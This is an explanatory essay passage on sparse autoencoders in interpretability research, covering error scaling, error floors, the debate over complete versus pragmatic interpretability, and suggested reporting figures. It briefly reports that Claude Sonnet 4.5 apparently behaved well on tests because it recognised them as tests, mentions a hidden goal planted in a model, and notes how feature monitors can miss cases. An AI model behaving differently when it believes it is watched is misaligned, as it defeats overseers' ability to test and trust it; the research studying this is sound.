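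In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported negative results from using SAE features to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, including requests disguised with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). An ordinary linear probe on the activations was nearly perfect, even on types of jailbreak that weren't in its training data. A probe that used a single SAE feature couldn't fit even the training data. A probe that used about 20 features worked on familiar kinds of prompt but did distinctly worse on new ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

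The SAEs helped Smith and colleagues notice misleading patterns in their dataset, although Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) achieved similar results on such tasks with simpler methods in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. Smith and colleagues decided to give SAE research a lower priority. They doubted that SAEs find a model's true concepts and were unsure whether such concepts exist, but they did not call SAEs useless.

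Neel Nanda's team, which produced those results, later gave up complete reverse-engineering as its goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues for measuring progress on tasks with a clear connection to safety. The team now regards reconstruction error as a poor target, because nobody knows what a lower but nonzero error implies about what an SAE can do. Nanda (2025) presented the same change in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Wiblin, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast, summarised him as thinking that the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead". The team's essay is more guarded and does not rule out that ambitious work could succeed with more time and investment.

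Leo Gao of OpenAI, whose scaling law was the first sign of an error floor, defends the goal of fully understanding how neural networks work in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a statement of his personal views. He concedes that this "might not even be possible", and says that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests he can think of. His evidence of progress comes from sparse models, which are trained to have few connections. In 2022, researchers used more than 1,500 attention channels to explain one simple behaviour of an ordinary model. In the sparse models, half a dozen channels and neurons explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity.

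One commenter on the essay replied that no one can fully understand a model because it contains too much detail about the world to hold in mind. The commenter argued that answering only one question at a time doesn't avoid this problem, since a perfect answer must show that nothing hidden elsewhere in the model invalidates it.

The disagreement continued through 2026. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat ambitious and pragmatic interpretability as two of six research orientations. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that comparing interpretability with methods that ignore a model's internals rewards whatever improves the score, even if it produces no understanding. In June, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still described SAEs as a valuable tool. Goodfire, an interpretability company, writes in *On Optimism for Interpretability* that it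 believes people can engineer frontier AI systems to be understandable. None of these researchers claims that anyone has completely explained a large language model.

### What a lower error would cost

If reconstruction error is proportional to n^(−α), where n is the dictionary width, dividing the error by f requires a dictionary f^(1/α) times as wide. For the three layers of Gemma 2 2B with the most SAE widths, Zaher and colleagues estimated exponents from 0.23 down to 0.12 at k = 50, using a fit without an error floor.

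| Reduction in error | Increase in width at α = 0.23 | Increase in width at α = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 1.6 times | 2.4 times |
| 50 percent | 20 times | 320 times |
| 90 percent | 22,000 times | 215 million times |

Halving the error of an SAE with 65,536 directions would take about 1.3 million directions at the higher exponent (α = 0.23) and 21 million at the lower one (α = 0.12). The larger SAE would have about 97 billion parameters and would describe one layer of a model with fewer than 3 billion. Wider SAEs also need more training text. If the amount of text grows with width according to Gao and colleagues' rule, and compute per token is proportional to width, halving the error takes about 145 times as much compute at α = 0.23 and 14,000 times as much at α = 0.12.

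These figures assume that the error can fall to zero. When Zaher and colleagues included a floor, the exponents at the three layers were nearly the same, between 0.38 and 0.40, so almost all the difference between the layers comes from the floor. The two sets of exponents imply that, for an SAE with 16,384 directions, the floor makes up about a third of the error at the least curved layer and nearly two thirds at the most curved. Halving the error would take about 38 times the width at the least curved layer and would be impossible at any width at the most curved, because half the current error is below the floor.

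The number of directions needed rises steeply as the error approaches its minimum. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* gives a curve for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, where an SAE with a million directions leaves 21.9 percent of the variance unexplained. By that curve, lowering this to 20 percent would take about 16 million directions, and lowering it to 19 percent would take about 850 million. A dictionary of any size would leave at least 18.6 percent unexplained.

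Allowing more active directions lowers the floor only slightly while the code stays sparse. With the constants for GPT-4, going from 50 to 200 active directions lowers it from 0.19 to 0.17.

Nobody has ruled out that the fitted floor is error that shrinks very slowly. If it is, a wide enough dictionary could reach any target, but it would have to be wider than the table suggests.

### The argument from dimensionality and its replies

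The argument against complete interpretability concerns layers where activations vary in many independent ways or lie on strongly curved surfaces. In these layers, a few dozen straight directions capture only part of the variation, and widening the dictionary reduces the unexplained part slowly or not at all. If that part affects what the model does, no SAE of practical size can explain these layers completely.

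The claim that dimensionality predicts error depends mostly on measurements of intrinsic dimension and curvature in one family of models. A slowly decaying variance spectrum can't support the claim on its own, because each token's representation can be an exact sum of 32 directions even when the spectrum is nearly flat.

Some of what an SAE misses probably doesn't matter to the model, since SAEs trained to preserve a model's output can have high reconstruction error and do little harm. But experiments that restored or removed SAE errors show that ordinary errors contain information the model uses. Smith and colleagues found that linear probes trained on SAE reconstructions were significantly worse at recognising unfamiliar kinds of harmful requests than probes trained on the original activations. The SAEs had therefore discarded information about harmful intent, although a probe can't show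 whether the model relies on that information. Dimensions with low variance aren't necessarily unimportant either. In visual cortex, minor dimensions respond consistently to the same images.

A better reply is that other dictionaries may capture what ordinary SAEs miss. The argument applies only to sparse sums of fixed, straight directions, and dictionaries made of multi-dimensional blocks recovered known manifolds much better in synthetic data. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* also found that using the outputs of SAEs from earlier parts of the model reduced the nonlinear error more than searching for better active directions in the same dictionary did. Part of the error at one layer is therefore predictable from what SAEs found earlier. None of these methods has come close to removing all the error in a language model, but the evidence does not rule out a method that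 could.

Gao's sparse models avoid the problem by changing the network instead of the dictionary. This approach doesn't explain existing models, though Gao thinks researchers could probably extend the techniques to do so.

Even if complete interpretability is out of reach, safety may need only particular features. Smith and colleagues suggest that a decent approximation to a model's computation could be enough to detect deception or debug an unexplained failure. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a case in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this awareness from its activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 percent. They didn't need a complete dictionary, and SAE directions worked no better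 than a direction found by a simpler method.

This reply works for problems that researchers already suspect. The linear probe for harmful requests needed labelled examples, and the Sonnet researchers had to think of evaluation awareness before they could remove it. SAEs can help with unknown problems, and have helped researchers discover a hidden goal planted in a model. But finding one hidden goal doesn't show that there are no others. Barez and colleagues warn that safety guarantees built on incomplete understanding "may fail unexpectedly".

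Monitoring a known feature can also miss cases, because a feature that responds only when its concept is present can still fail to respond to many instances of it. Researchers at Anthropic found some evidence that several features together represent a broad topic, so a monitor that watched only one could miss cases that the others would detect.

### What to report for each layer

A careful study could give five figures for every layer it covers. The list is a suggestion based on the evidence above, not an established standard.

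| Figure | Details needed to interpret it |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction error at matched sparsity | The number of active directions, the quantity that divides the error, and the treatment of the first token and other very long activations |
| Width exponent | The widths compared and the number of training tokens for each |
| Error floor | The widths and the fitted formula, or "not identifiable" if there are fewer than three widths |
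| Dimensionality | The estimator and the sample of tokens, plus centring and the choice of eigenvalues or singular values for linear measures, or the neighbourhood size for intrinsic dimension |
| Loss recovered | The comparison that counts as zero, and the increase in prediction loss itself |

Most of this information exists for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. If the fit is right, the gap between the widest SAE's error and the fitted floor means that widening the dictionary further would remove at most about three percentage points of error.

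Reports should give the loss in both forms because a high percentage can hide a large effect, as it did for the largest SAE on GPT-4. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* recommends using such behavioural measures as the main test of an SAE and explained variance as a secondary one. It also cautions that the gap between the two kinds of measure is not evidence of a hard limit on interpretability.

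The floor would be the hardest figure to supply, since even Gemma Scope has enough widths at only six of Gemma 2's 68 layers.
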